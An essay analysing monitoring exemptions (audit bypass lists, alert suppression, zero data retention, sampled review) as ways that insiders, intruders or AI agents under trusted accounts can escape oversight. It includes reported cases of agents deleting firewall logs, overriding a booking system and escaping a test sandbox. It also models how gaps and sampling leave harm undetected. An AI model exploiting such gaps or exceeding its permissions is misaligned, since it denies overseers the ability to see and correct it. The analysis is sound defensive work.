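# Monitoring exemptions as an attack surface when AI agents act under trusted identities

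## Accounts, privileges and monitoring

A computer system ties each request to an account, looks up what that account may do, and usually logs the result. Organisations watch some accounts less closely than others, usually because they trust the people or programs using them and because close monitoring costs money and slows work down. For example, they may check a backup program, a senior administrator or a security-testing team less often than an ordinary employee. A monitoring exemption is a decision or default that gives an action less recording, examination or response because of who performs it or where. The exemption also benefits anyone else who acts through the trusted account. Companies now also give accounts to AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take actions over many steps.

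Suppose, for example, that a retailer keeps its customer and order records in a database. At two o'clock every night, a scheduled program logs in to the database with nobody operating it, reads every table and writes a copy to a storage server in another building. If the database breaks, the company restores it from the copy.

### Authentication, authorisation and audit

When the job connects, the database first verifies its identity, which is called authentication. A person might type a password, while the job presents a secret key that an administrator stored for it. The database then checks whether the account is allowed to perform the requested operation, which is called authorisation. The backup account may read every table but may not change or delete any of them. Finally, the database records the time, the account, the operation and the outcome, so that someone can later work out what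 happened and why. Keeping and reviewing that record is called audit.

Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, calls these three the gold standard of security because all three words begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. He describes a guard standing between a valuable object and the "principals" who make requests of it. A principal is usually a person, but it can also be a group, a machine or a program. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. An investigator can thus establish from the database's log that the backup account read the customer table, but may not be able to tell which person or piece of code was using the account at the time.

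Systems need auditing as well as a guard, partly because guards make mistakes. The course notes in MIT PDOS's *Architecting a secure system* treat auditing as a way to limit the damage when a system allows a request it should have refused. Lampson argues more broadly that security in ordinary life depends more on police than on locks. Perfect locks cost too much and get in everyone's way, so a door lock only has to put off the casual burglar, and the prospect of punishment deters others. If Lampson is right, an organisation that stops auditing an account gives up the more valuable part of its protection, even if it keeps all its access controls.

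### Privileged accounts and service accounts

Privileged accounts can do things that ordinary accounts cannot, such as creating other accounts, changing permissions or switching off a log. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as one who is "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. Under this definition, trust follows from authorisation, so a user can count as trusted even if nobody has recently checked whether they still deserve it.

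A service account is an account that software uses to reach other systems. The nightly job needs one because no employee is awake to log in for it, and because a job running under an employee's own account would stop working when that employee left. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* says that a program which authenticates as a service account can reach everything the account can, even if its task requires little of that access. NIST's *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* counts service accounts among privileged accounts. The backup account fits that category because it can read every customer record the retailer holds, which few of the staff can do.

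Service accounts are also harder to manage than personal ones. When an employee leaves, the personnel department tells someone to close their account. A service account belongs to no employee, as Google Cloud notes in its guidance for administrators, so this process doesn't cover it, and the account can remain after its program is retired. It also tends to gain access as developers add functions to the program, and people forget to remove access it no longer needs. Some Google services create a default account that may start out able to read and modify everything in a project, depending on the organisation's settings. Google Cloud describes this automatic access as a convenience and advises customers to turn it off.

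Lampson's explanation for the drift is that too little access draws a complaint straight away, whereas too much goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. If the backup account cannot read a new table, the backup fails and an administrator hears about it in the morning, but nothing fails when the account gains the power to delete tables, so the administrator is not alerted.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

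Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The nightly job, for example, should be able to read the database but not alter it, and to add new copies to the storage server but not remove old ones. Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for the rule. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs to examine when misuse is suspected. The second reason bears directly on monitoring. If only one account can read the whole database and the whole database leaks, investigators can start with that account.

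Even a backup account with only the privileges it needs is dangerous to lose control of, because a program that copies everything must be able to read everything.

Separation of duties deals with some of what remains by dividing a sensitive task among several people, so that none of them can do harm and hide it without help. Under the NIST text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the staff who administer access should not also administer audit. At the retailer, the administrator who sets the backup account's permissions should not be able to edit the log of what the account does. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related safeguard, a lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. A company with only one database administrator would need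 someone else to take on half of that person's duties.

### Recording, examining, responding

Monitoring has three steps: recording actions, examining the record for signs of harm, and responding to what turns up. Any one of them can fail while the other two work as designed.

A record may be missing because someone deleted it or because it was never made. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a company gives an AI agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, so analysts no longer have those logs to review. Even without deletion, the retailer's database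 may log the nightly read while the storage server logs nothing, in which case nobody can tell who fetched the copy afterwards.

Saltzer and Schroeder already pointed out that an intruder who breaks into a system may be able to tamper with the records stored inside it. The directorate's remedy is to keep agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs.

A complete log is useful only if someone examines it with the right expectations. AI agents make this harder because, as the directorate notes, their long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, often repetitive or loosely structured, and they can work faster than people can follow. The nightly job reads every customer record, so a detector that learned from past behaviour will treat mass reading by this account as normal, even though the same read by a sales clerk should set off an alarm.

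Responding to suspicious activity is also difficult. If an analyst notices that the backup account has written a second copy to an unfamiliar place, suspending the account stops the backups, and the analyst may be wrong about what the copy means. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same dilemma for any owner who revokes access while someone is using a file: waiting leaves sensitive data exposed, but cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. Even if the analyst suspends the account, the suspension may not take effect, because some systems check permissions only at start-up and rely on the stored result afterwards. The backup job could then continue after its permission has been revoked, and the directorate warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale approval. The 1975 survey's rule against this is that a system should check every access to every object.

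### Three actors behind one account

The harm in these examples can come from an insider, an intruder or an AI agent.

*Defining Insider Threats*, an introduction to the subject by the US cyber security agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This covers almost every employee, and nearly all of them are harmless. For monitoring, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as someone who misuses access that the organisation legitimately granted.

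An intruder with stolen credentials was never granted access, but many systems accept anyone with a working password or key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about accounts for AI agents, explains that a typical key for calling an online service does not prove identity, and anyone who has the key can use it. These keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A misaligned agent is an AI agent that knowingly pursues goals, or uses methods, that its operators did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. In August, a notice from the directorate (2026) described a real and fairly minor case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting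 list. The user wanted the classes but had not approved the method. This was misalignment in the strict sense only if the assistant recognised that it was going past what the user would accept. If it simply misread the gym's rules, it made a mistake, though the result was much the same.

The retailer's second copy could have at least three explanations. The database administrator may be about to join a competitor and have edited the nightly job. An outsider may have found the key in a configuration file and logged in at two in the morning. Or the company may have replaced the old script with an AI agent and told it to have a usable backup ready by four, and the agent, finding the storage server slow, put a copy in an online folder that it knew the company had not approved. In each case, the database's log may hold the same entry, showing that the backup account was allowed to read all tables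 at two o'clock.

Other records can sometimes reveal that a trusted account has been misused. An intruder may connect from an unfamiliar address, and an edited script may leave a trace where the company keeps its code. But these records help only if someone has kept them and thinks to compare them. Google Cloud's audit logs record the service account that performed an action but not the application using it, so when several programs share an account, an investigator may be unable to tell which one acted. In the trade publication SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, SailPoint's security chief, says that when credentials are legitimate, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. He also counts AI agents as insiders. SailPoint sells identity software, so his claim deserves some caution, but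 the Australian Signals Directorate, which has no product to sell, takes a similar view. It says that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

The difference matters because it determines the remedy. Replacing the key shuts out the intruder, at least until the new key is stolen. It does not stop an administrator who can edit the job, or an agent that receives the new key with its next task.

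### Attack surface, and how agents came to hold accounts

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which someone could get in, make the system do something, or take data out. For the nightly job, it includes the database login, the key and the file that holds it, the machine that runs the program, the storage server, and everyone who can edit the script. Google Cloud warns that someone who can modify an automated pipeline or a machine with an attached service account may be able to use that account's permissions, even without permission to use the account directly.

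Replacing the script with an AI agent enlarges the attack surface again. The directorate counts every tool, outside data source and memory store that an agent uses as another way in, because text the agent reads can carry hidden instructions (prompt injection). Someone who wanted to change what the old script did had to alter the script, its settings or the machine it ran on, but altering something an agent reads may be enough to change what the agent does.

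Programs had accounts long before AI agents existed, and agents mostly got theirs the same way. NIST's post describes a hasty process. Employees shared their passwords with agents. Developers gave agents long-lived keys because that was the quickest way to get a prototype running, often with far broader permissions than the task required. Others ran agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so that the agent could act as the employee and access whatever the employee could. Businesses were under pressure to show a return on AI spending, and NIST regards the resulting problems as ones identity specialists have been fighting for decades.

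Least privilege assumes that somebody can list in advance what a program will need, and for a backup script the list is short. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask readers, as an open question, how to apply the rule to an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable when an organisation deploys it. If the organisation grants too little access, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and NIST warns that people who receive such requests all day learn to click "allow" without reading them. If it grants too much, only monitoring will reveal how the agent uses the extra access.

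## What counts as a monitoring exemption

Monitoring shows what an agent does with extra access only if the organisation watches the agent's account as closely as it watches others. A monitoring exemption exists when the organisation watches less closely because of who is acting or where. An action is exempt to the extent that the organisation would have recorded more, looked harder or reacted sooner if an ordinary account had done the same thing in an ordinary place. For example, the retailer's backup account has an exemption if the security team has set its detector to skip a mass read that the team would investigate if a sales clerk's account had made it.

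"Who" can mean a person, a program, a team or a customer, and "where" can mean a network address, a folder, a test environment or the task in hand. An exemption can come with the product or grow out of habit, without anyone choosing it. It is relative to how the organisation monitors others, so a company that monitors nobody grants no exemptions, though it is worse off than one that monitors everybody except its backup program.

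### Neighbouring conditions

A monitoring exemption is different from privilege, though people easily confuse them because the same accounts often have both. Privilege is the power to act, and an organisation can fully monitor a powerful account. For example, Google Cloud logs administrators' configuration changes, and customers cannot turn that log off, according to its guide *Enable Data Access audit logs*. The same guide suggests internal testing accounts as candidates for an exemption, and those may have very little power.

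A coverage gap usually arises without anyone deciding that an account deserves trust. Google Cloud leaves the logs of who read or wrote data off by default for nearly all its services. That is a gap because the default applies to everyone. A customer who turns the logs on can then list "exempted principals" whose access the system will not record, and these are clear exemptions. GuardDuty, the threat-detection service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has another gap. According to AWS's support article *Why didn't GuardDuty generate any finding types after I activated GuardDuty*, it examines the internet addresses that a customer's machines look up only if the lookups go through Amazon's default service. Most customers who use a different lookup service probably aren't trying to avoid GuardDuty. An administrator who moved a favoured team to one to spare it alerts would have created an exemption,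 even though the logs would look the same.

Disabling a block lets through an action that a safeguard would otherwise stop. If the action is still logged and somebody still reads the log, monitoring has not changed. For example, Microsoft lets administrators run a sign-in rule in report-only mode, in which it stops nobody. AI companies often disable blocks for tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes test runs in which the company deliberately ran its Claude models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic also ran contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Neither example alone shows whether anyone was monitoring the activity.

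An organisation that reviews a random one in a hundred requests leaves most of them unread, but this is sampling rather than an exemption as long as every account has the same chance of review. It becomes an exemption when that chance depends on who is acting or where. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where by the company's own account its work on monitoring internal coding agents missed evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A model under test therefore seems to have received less scrutiny than one writing code for Anthropic's staff.

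In Exchange, Microsoft's email system, an administrator can grant an account a monitoring exemption by letting it bypass mailbox logging. The account can then open any mailbox it has permission to open and delete messages there without leaving an entry in the mailbox log, according to Microsoft's *Set-MailboxAuditBypassAssociation*. Such an exemption works as designed, whereas a software flaw lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent, as when OpenAI's models used an unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed test environment. A vendor can patch a flaw, but someone has to decide to withdraw an exemption, and whoever granted it usually had a reason.

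### Sorting exemptions

Exemptions differ in what the organisation relaxes, on what ground, and whether anyone has written it down.

Like the Exchange bypass, some of the terms that AI companies offer their customers relax recording. By default, OpenAI logs how customers use its models to detect abuse. It keeps these logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have prompts and responses left out of the logs. One option, Zero Data Retention, also stops some OpenAI services from storing responses for later use.

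Other exemptions keep the record but reduce how much it is reviewed. For some models, OpenAI reserves the right to replace Zero Data Retention with an arrangement in which it stores the customer's content in encrypted form and allows human review only if the law requires it. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, authorised employees may review content that automated systems have flagged, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for "modified abuse monitoring".

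An exemption can also apply only to the response. GuardDuty customers can write suppression rules for alerts they don't want to see. GuardDuty still generates a matching alert but archives it immediately and does not forward it to the customer's other security tools, according to AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty*. The customer can view the archived alert for 90 days.

The step at which an exemption applies determines what an investigator can recover later. GuardDuty lets customers list trusted internet addresses, and activity from those addresses may then produce no alert. AWS recommends suppression rules instead, so that customers can still find out what GuardDuty detected. By the same reasoning, an exemption from recording is the most serious kind, because it may leave nothing to investigate.

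Still, a rule that relaxes the response by hiding alerts from people can also weaken the automatic examination. One GuardDuty feature links separate alerts to detect multi-stage attacks, but it ignores archived ones. AWS gives the example of a customer who archives every alert about its container clusters, the groups of machines that run packaged applications. GuardDuty then cannot use those alerts to detect an intruder who breaks into one container, obtains privileged credentials there and goes on to access sensitive data.

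An exemption can be based on identity, environment, task or customer status. The Exchange bypass is based on identity, and the list of trusted addresses is based on environment. AWS suggests combining criteria for a vulnerability scanner, a program that probes a company's own machines for weaknesses. Its rule archives an alert only if it is about port scanning (checking which network entry points on a machine are open) and comes from a machine that runs the scanner. GuardDuty still raises the alarm if an intruder takes over that machine and uses it for something else. Customer status is a much less precise criterion. Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring on Azure only to customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Microsoft vets the customer as a whole, but a large customer may have thousands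 of employees and programs that Microsoft has not vetted individually.

A written exemption can at least be found. Google Cloud stores its exempted principals in the same policy file as the customer's permissions, and its console shows how many there are. But the team that runs an individual project can only add exemptions to those set by the parent organisation, not remove them. Microsoft tells customers who rely on mailbox logs to check the Exchange bypass list regularly, because anyone on it can act without being logged. Microsoft's *Use access reviews to manage users excluded from Conditional Access policies* recommends periodic reviews of users left out of sign-in rules, which give auditors proof that someone has looked at the exceptions.

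A silent exemption has no entry to review. For example, analysts may have stopped opening alerts about a certain team. Other exemptions are written down, but where the people affected are unlikely to look. Microsoft's Defender antivirus automatically skips certain operating-system files, and on servers it leaves some folders out of its real-time scans. Microsoft publishes this, but a customer who hasn't read the documentation may believe that the antivirus checks everything. Google offers customers a log of when its staff access their content, and it lists the exceptions publicly in Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*. One exception covers access that the law forbids Google to disclose, so a customer can know that the exemption exists without ever knowing whether Google has used it.

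### Why organisations grant them

False alarms are probably the most familiar reason for an exemption. A vulnerability scanner behaves like an intruder looking for a way in, so a detector is right to report it, but the analyst learns nothing new from the alert. If the scanner runs every night, the analyst has to close the same alert every morning and may be slower to notice a different one. How badly false alarms crowd out real ones depends on how rare real attacks are. The case for an exemption is strongest when the organisation has already investigated the alert several times, because an exemption written in advance is a guess about what will be harmless. AWS accordingly advises customers to write suppression rules only after they have repeatedly identified the same false alarm.

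Monitoring also costs money, uses computing power, and sometimes damages what it is meant to protect. Microsoft recommends the Exchange bypass for trusted programs that open mailboxes so often that their entries overwhelm the log. The case for exempting files from virus scanning is stronger, because a scanner may lock a file while reading it, and another program that needs the file then has to wait or fails. Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers that are running Windows* warns that scanning certain Windows security files can corrupt security databases or prevent a security policy from taking effect. Even so, Microsoft calls exclusions a last resort and says a system is safer without them. It also advises against excluding every file with a given extension, since unrelated files may share it.

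Speed is a common reason for monitoring exemptions, and often a poor one. In a 2026 survey by Delinea, fewer than one in three organisations said they consistently enforce security requirements when these conflict with business speed. Delinea sells identity-security products and presented the result in a sponsored article, so the figure is at best a rough guide. The argument for speed is stronger when a check has to finish before an action can go ahead. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, which can stop a test model's action before it runs. Such a check could delay each of the thousands of steps an agent may take. That is a reason to examine some actions afterwards instead, or to let them through without approval, but it is a weak reason not to record them, because writing a log entry seldom causes much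 delay.

Privacy and confidentiality are harder to answer, because keeping a record can itself cause harm. Privacy concerns the people whose details appear in the record, such as a hospital's patients. Confidentiality concerns what an organisation has promised or is obliged to keep secret. For example, a law firm that uses an AI model to prepare a case may have to show it privileged material. If the AI company stores the conversation, a reviewer might read that material or a thief might steal it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers said that rules often restrict who may see such material, and that any human reviewer therefore has to be one of their own staff.

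The objection is that some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, or spread it over several accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Anthropic also reports misuse by people who had stolen or misappropriated business customers' credentials. Such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. An exemption granted to a respectable bank would also cover anyone who had stolen the bank's credentials.

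Anthropic therefore began storing customers' conversations for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept, and the company now lets eligible ones use the model without storage for a limited time. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, automated checks still run on each request as it arrives, so the exemption removes the stored record and the chance to find anything by reviewing it. Both companies are also introducing systems that look for patterns across conversations without letting staff read them. In OpenAI's version, staff learn an alert's category and severity but not the content behind it. These are commercial products, and the companies have an interest in presenting them as a full answer to both concerns. But if they work, privacy and confidentiality justify limits on who reads the record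 and where it is kept, and are much weaker reasons for keeping no record.

The last common reason is that safeguards can distort a test. If a filter stops a model at the first step of breaking into a computer network, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have succeeded and might wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Anthropic gives accurate measurement as a reason for letting outside testers use models with reduced safeguards. This is a good argument for disabling safeguards that block the model, but not for turning off monitoring. Anthropic now asks the same testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end the run if the model goes outside the scope of the exercise.

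Training is a harder case because a model may learn from the monitor's reactions how to avoid it. When Anthropic added a classifier to its riskier training environments, it changed the design to avoid rewarding evasion. For this reason, a developer might reasonably keep a monitor's verdicts out of the training signal while still recording what the model does and having someone read the records.

### Borderline cases

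Many companies require administrators to confirm each sign-in on a phone. If the phone network fails, this requirement may lock all of them out. Microsoft therefore advises customers of its cloud identity service to keep at least two emergency access accounts, also called break-glass accounts. These have permanent and very broad administrator rights, and customers are supposed to exclude them from any rule that could block a sign-in.

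This exemption applies to access rules, not to monitoring, and an emergency account is probably watched more closely than an ordinary administrator's. Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators, at the highest severity level, every time someone signs in to such an account. After each use, a team should establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check what the person did. At least every 90 days, the organisation should test that the account works and that the alerts fire. The user still needs a strong credential, such as a physical security key, which Microsoft recommends keeping in a fireproof safe.

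An organisation can easily turn an emergency account into a monitoring exemption by leaving it out of the sign-in rules, as Microsoft advises, without also setting up the recommended alert. Testing the account carries a smaller risk. Microsoft sensibly suggests telling the monitoring staff when a test is under way, but an intruder who signed in during the test would set off an alert that the staff were expecting. If they dismissed it without checking who had signed in, the account would be exempt from any response until the test ended. Even a proper check may not identify the user, because several administrators can share an emergency account. Microsoft mentions individual emergency accounts as an alternative, which make people more accountable.

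A folder excluded from virus scanning counts as an exemption. It is based on the environment, because the antivirus program would examine the same file anywhere else, and it benefits anyone who can put a file in the folder. Exclusions vary considerably in how much monitoring they remove. On servers, Microsoft's antivirus automatically leaves some folders out of real-time scans but still covers them in full scans, so it may still find a harmful file there, only later. On Linux, Microsoft's antivirus exclusions leave its other threat detection running, while its global exclusions also remove alerts and any visibility of the excluded item. An administrator who only wants to stop a scanner from slowing down a database may not need a global exclusion.

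Suppose next that the retailer's chief executive wants to keep merger plans in her mailbox out of the monitoring system. The Exchange bypass list is the wrong tool for this. It exempts the account that opens a mailbox rather than the mailbox itself, and an administrator cannot limit the exemption to a single mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Bypass a user account from mailbox audit logging in Exchange 2013*. If the administrator puts the executive's assistant on the list, Exchange also stops logging what the assistant does in every other mailbox the assistant can open. The company could instead log all access to the executive's mailbox and let only a senior lawyer review the log. There is no exemption if the lawyer reviews it as thoroughly as the security team would have, but if the lawyer never reviews it, the mailbox has an exemption from examination, probably a silent one.

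Traffic sampled at a low rate is poorly monitored, but it is exempt only if the rate is low because of whose traffic it is. OpenAI's treatment of certain approved customers of one service is a borderline case. The company logs all use of its services by default, but for these customers it may keep only flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. This is an exemption, even though some examination continues and the sampling may be random, because it applies only to approved customers.

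The hardest exemption to spot occurs when an analyst dismisses an alert because its source is familiar. The system has recorded the action and a detector has flagged it, so two of the three steps have worked. Suppose the alert reports a port scan from the company's own scanner. A proper response is to check that the scan ran at its scheduled time and against its usual targets. An analyst who closes the alert on the scanner's name alone has given the scanner an exemption at the response step. The record may contain only the words "false positive" in either case.

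Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and some of the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has not said whether the reviewers misjudged the environments or trusted the colleagues who built them, and only the latter would be an exemption. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Counting dismissals by source might help tell these explanations apart, since honest errors should be spread fairly widely, while an exemption would show up as one source whose alerts analysts almost always close. A harmless scanner would produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to reopen a few of the closed alerts and check them.

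## Why an exemption creates risk, and how much

If analysts close a scanner's alerts unread, nobody is worse off as long as the scanner only scans. An exemption of this kind creates risk if four things are true:

1. Someone, or some program, may come to use the trusted identity harmfully.
2. They can do serious harm with it.
3. They can get into the exempt position, or are already in it.
4. When the organisation watches less, it notices harm later.

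Each premise has a familiar reply. Vetting should keep harmful people out of trusted positions, access limits should keep the harm small, secrecy should stop anyone from finding the unwatched accounts, and other defences should catch what the monitor misses. These safeguards can be useful even if they are incomplete. The expected loss is roughly the chance of misuse times the damage per month times the number of months before anyone notices, so halving any one of these factors halves the loss.

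### Vetting

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. In 64% of cases the organisation had run a background check before hiring the person, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying, so more than half of these fraudsters had passed a check cleanly. In the remaining 12% of checks, the organisation found something worrying and hired the person anyway.

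Vetting may still be useful, since these figures cover only people who were hired and then committed fraud, and don't show how many would-be fraudsters the checks turned away. But a pre-hire background check happens only once. ACFE found a median loss of $50,000 when the fraudster had worked there for less than a year and $200,000 when they had worked there for more than ten. Part of the difference is presumably due to promotion, since long-serving staff tend to have more access. Even so, a ten-year-old background check is a poor reason to stop monitoring the people who can do the most damage.

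Vetting also applies to a person, not a credential, so an intruder using a vetted administrator's key has not been vetted. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is testing before deployment, but the agent will later work on tasks and read text that the testers never saw. Vetting probably makes misuse usefully less likely, but not by enough to ignore the remaining risk.

### Limited access

Limiting access is a better reply because it can remove the danger altogether. If an account can only read the canteen menu, it hardly matters who uses it or whether anyone is monitoring it, so an exemption is reasonable.

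Many of the accounts that organisations exempt need broad authority. A backup program has to read everything, and an administrator has to be able to change permissions. In ACFE's fraud cases, losses rose with authority, from a median of $50,000 for ordinary employees to $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Owners and executives also took money faster, at about $20,700 a month compared with $6,300 for ordinary employees.

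Limits also work only if the people who can lift them leave them in place. Investigators attributed 19% of the frauds mainly to someone overriding an existing control. Accounts also tend to gain access over the years, so an exemption that was harmless when granted may not be harmless now. Anyone who justifies an exemption by how little the account can do should check the account's current permissions and keep checking them while the exemption lasts.

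### Secrecy about coverage

Keeping an exemption secret may help a little against a stranger, but it does nothing against someone who already holds the exempt position, such as the administrator who maintains the backup job. That person doesn't need to look for a gap in the monitoring and may not even realise there is one.

Air pollution provides a rare measurement of how people behave when they know the monitoring schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US stations that measure airborne particles one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. Zou used daily satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around the stations on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the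 same county had recently had clean air. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day. Local governments seem to have been involved, since on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less.

The average gap of 1.6% is small, and most of the pollution evidently did not change with the monitoring schedule. But the effect could be larger inside a computer system, because choosing when to copy a file is much easier than rescheduling a city's traffic. The gap also appeared mainly where a bad reading would have had serious consequences, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

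In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) argue that an audit, like a cipher, should still work when the adversary knows the method. The adversary must not know which events the auditor will examine. If the auditor chooses them at random, the organisation can publish the rule without revealing the choices in advance. But anyone who learns of a fixed exemption knows which events the auditor will skip.

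### Other layers of defence

Monitoring is only one way to detect harm, and a minor one for fraud. Tips exposed 43% of ACFE's fraud cases, and together with internal audits and management reviews they exposed more than 70%. A company with observant staff and a good hotline may therefore lose less than expected by leaving an account unmonitored.

The frauds that monitoring did expose were caught sooner, however. Surveillance caught them after a median of six months and automated transaction checks after seven, compared with 12 months for tips and 24 for police notification. Frauds that ended within six months cost a median of $40,000, while those that lasted more than five years cost a median of $1.115 million.

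These correlations have other possible explanations. The police may hear mainly about large, well-hidden frauds that would have lasted longer anyway. Organisations that actively analysed their data discovered frauds after 9 months instead of 16 and lost $70,000 instead of $150,000, but larger organisations are much more likely to do such analysis and also have more controls of every other kind. ACFE's cases also exclude undiscovered frauds. Still, the difference in losses is about what one would expect from the delay alone. The median fraud cost $9,400 a month, so seven more months would cost about $66,000, and the actual difference was $80,000.

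Computer intrusions offer similar evidence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on break-ins the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025, reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant links the increase to intruders who stay longer, often in the devices that connect a company's network to the internet, which tend to lack standard monitoring. These are coverage gaps rather than exemptions, but the delay in detection should be similar whatever the reason monitoring is missing.

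Other layers of defence also protect some accounts better than others. Tips expose more human fraud than any other defence. More than half of ACFE's tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and suppliers, who had presumably noticed something odd about a person they dealt with. A program has no colleagues to notice odd behaviour, so tips probably protect service accounts and AI agents much less, which makes monitoring more important for them.

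### Share of activity and share of harm

Suppose an organisation exempts a share e of its activity from all monitoring and catches a fraction d of the harmful acts everywhere else. If harmful acts are equally likely anywhere in its activity, it catches a fraction (1 − e)d of them overall. With an exempt share of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%, the overall rate is 0.999 × 0.8, or 79.92%, so the exemption lowers detection by only 0.08 percentage points.

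The result is very different if the harm is concentrated in the exempt part. Let h be the share of the harm that occurs there, and g the chance that the organisation notices a harmful actor getting into that part and stops them. The organisation then catches a share (1 − h)d + hg of the harm. If half of the harm is in the exempt part and nobody monitors who gets in (g = 0), the detection rate falls to 40%. If all of the harm is there, the detection rate is g, and the 80% detection rate elsewhere makes no difference. A company that monitors 99.9% of its activity can therefore catch anything from none of the harm to 80% of it.

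Monitoring access to an exempt account works best against intruders, who have to log in with a stolen key and may do so from an unfamiliar place. An administrator who has held the account for years can log in without looking suspicious, so g is close to zero for that person unless someone else reviews changes to the nightly job and to the list of exemptions. An AI agent gets access when somebody gives it a task under the exempt account, which is an ordinary event and may not look suspicious either.

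### Risky work and poor visibility

Harm can be concentrated in exempt activity even if nobody is trying to hide, because organisations often exempt the work that is most likely to go wrong. A red team attacks its own employer's systems, so it frequently sets off alarms. An engineer making an emergency repair has no time for the usual checks and skips them. A developer removes an AI model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as in several of the 2026 tests in which models broke into real companies' systems.

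If an exempt action is r times as likely to be harmful as any other, exempt actions account for er / (er + 1 − e) of the harm. With the same exempt share of 0.1%, exempt actions that are 100 times as risky account for about 9% of the harm, and the overall detection rate falls from 80% to about 73%. At 1,000 times the risk, they account for half the harm, and the detection rate falls to 40%. If ten actions in a million are harmful, about five of them are then among the 1,000 exempt actions, so roughly one exempt action in 200 is harmful. That rate would be surprising for a backup program, but perhaps not for a team testing how well AI models can attack networks.

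According to Zou, the EPA often monitors more frequently where pollution is higher. But daily monitoring costs about twice as much per station as monitoring every sixth day, and when states complained about the expense, the agency began allowing less frequent monitoring case by case.

An organisation can test whether its exemptions coincide with its riskiest work. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tests whether local governments skip pollution monitoring when they expect bad air. It checks whether monitors shut down on days for which the governments had issued air-quality alerts. A company could similarly compare the periods when it relaxed monitoring with the projects its risk assessments had rated dangerous. A match would need attention whether or not anyone had intended it.

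### Sampling instead of exempting

An organisation that can't review every event can review a random sample. Let s be the share of events it reviews, and d the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful act. The chance of catching any one harmful act is sd, so the chance of catching at least one of n harmful acts is 1 − (1 − sd)^n. If it reviews 5% of events and recognises 80% of the harmful acts among them, it has a 4% chance of catching any one act and about an 87% chance of catching at least one of fifty. On average, the first catch comes at the 25th act.

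Sampling therefore works well against repeated misuse, such as a clerk looking up neighbours' medical records every week, but poorly against a single disastrous action. If one command can destroy all the backups, a 4% chance of noticing it afterwards is barely better than an exemption. The organisation needs a safeguard that checks every such command before it runs.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that each harmful act has the same chance of discovery whatever happened to the others. This fails if the organisation samples accounts instead of events. Suppose it reads everything done by 5% of accounts. It will almost certainly catch any repeat offender in the sample, but its chance of catching someone who acts fifty times is still only 5%, because that is the chance of sampling their account. Independence also fails if reviewers cannot recognise a particular kind of harm, because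 someone who keeps causing it will escape every time. The table gives the chance of catching at least one act in each case.

| Form of review | 1 act | 10 acts | 50 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of events, chosen independently | 4% | 34% | 87% |
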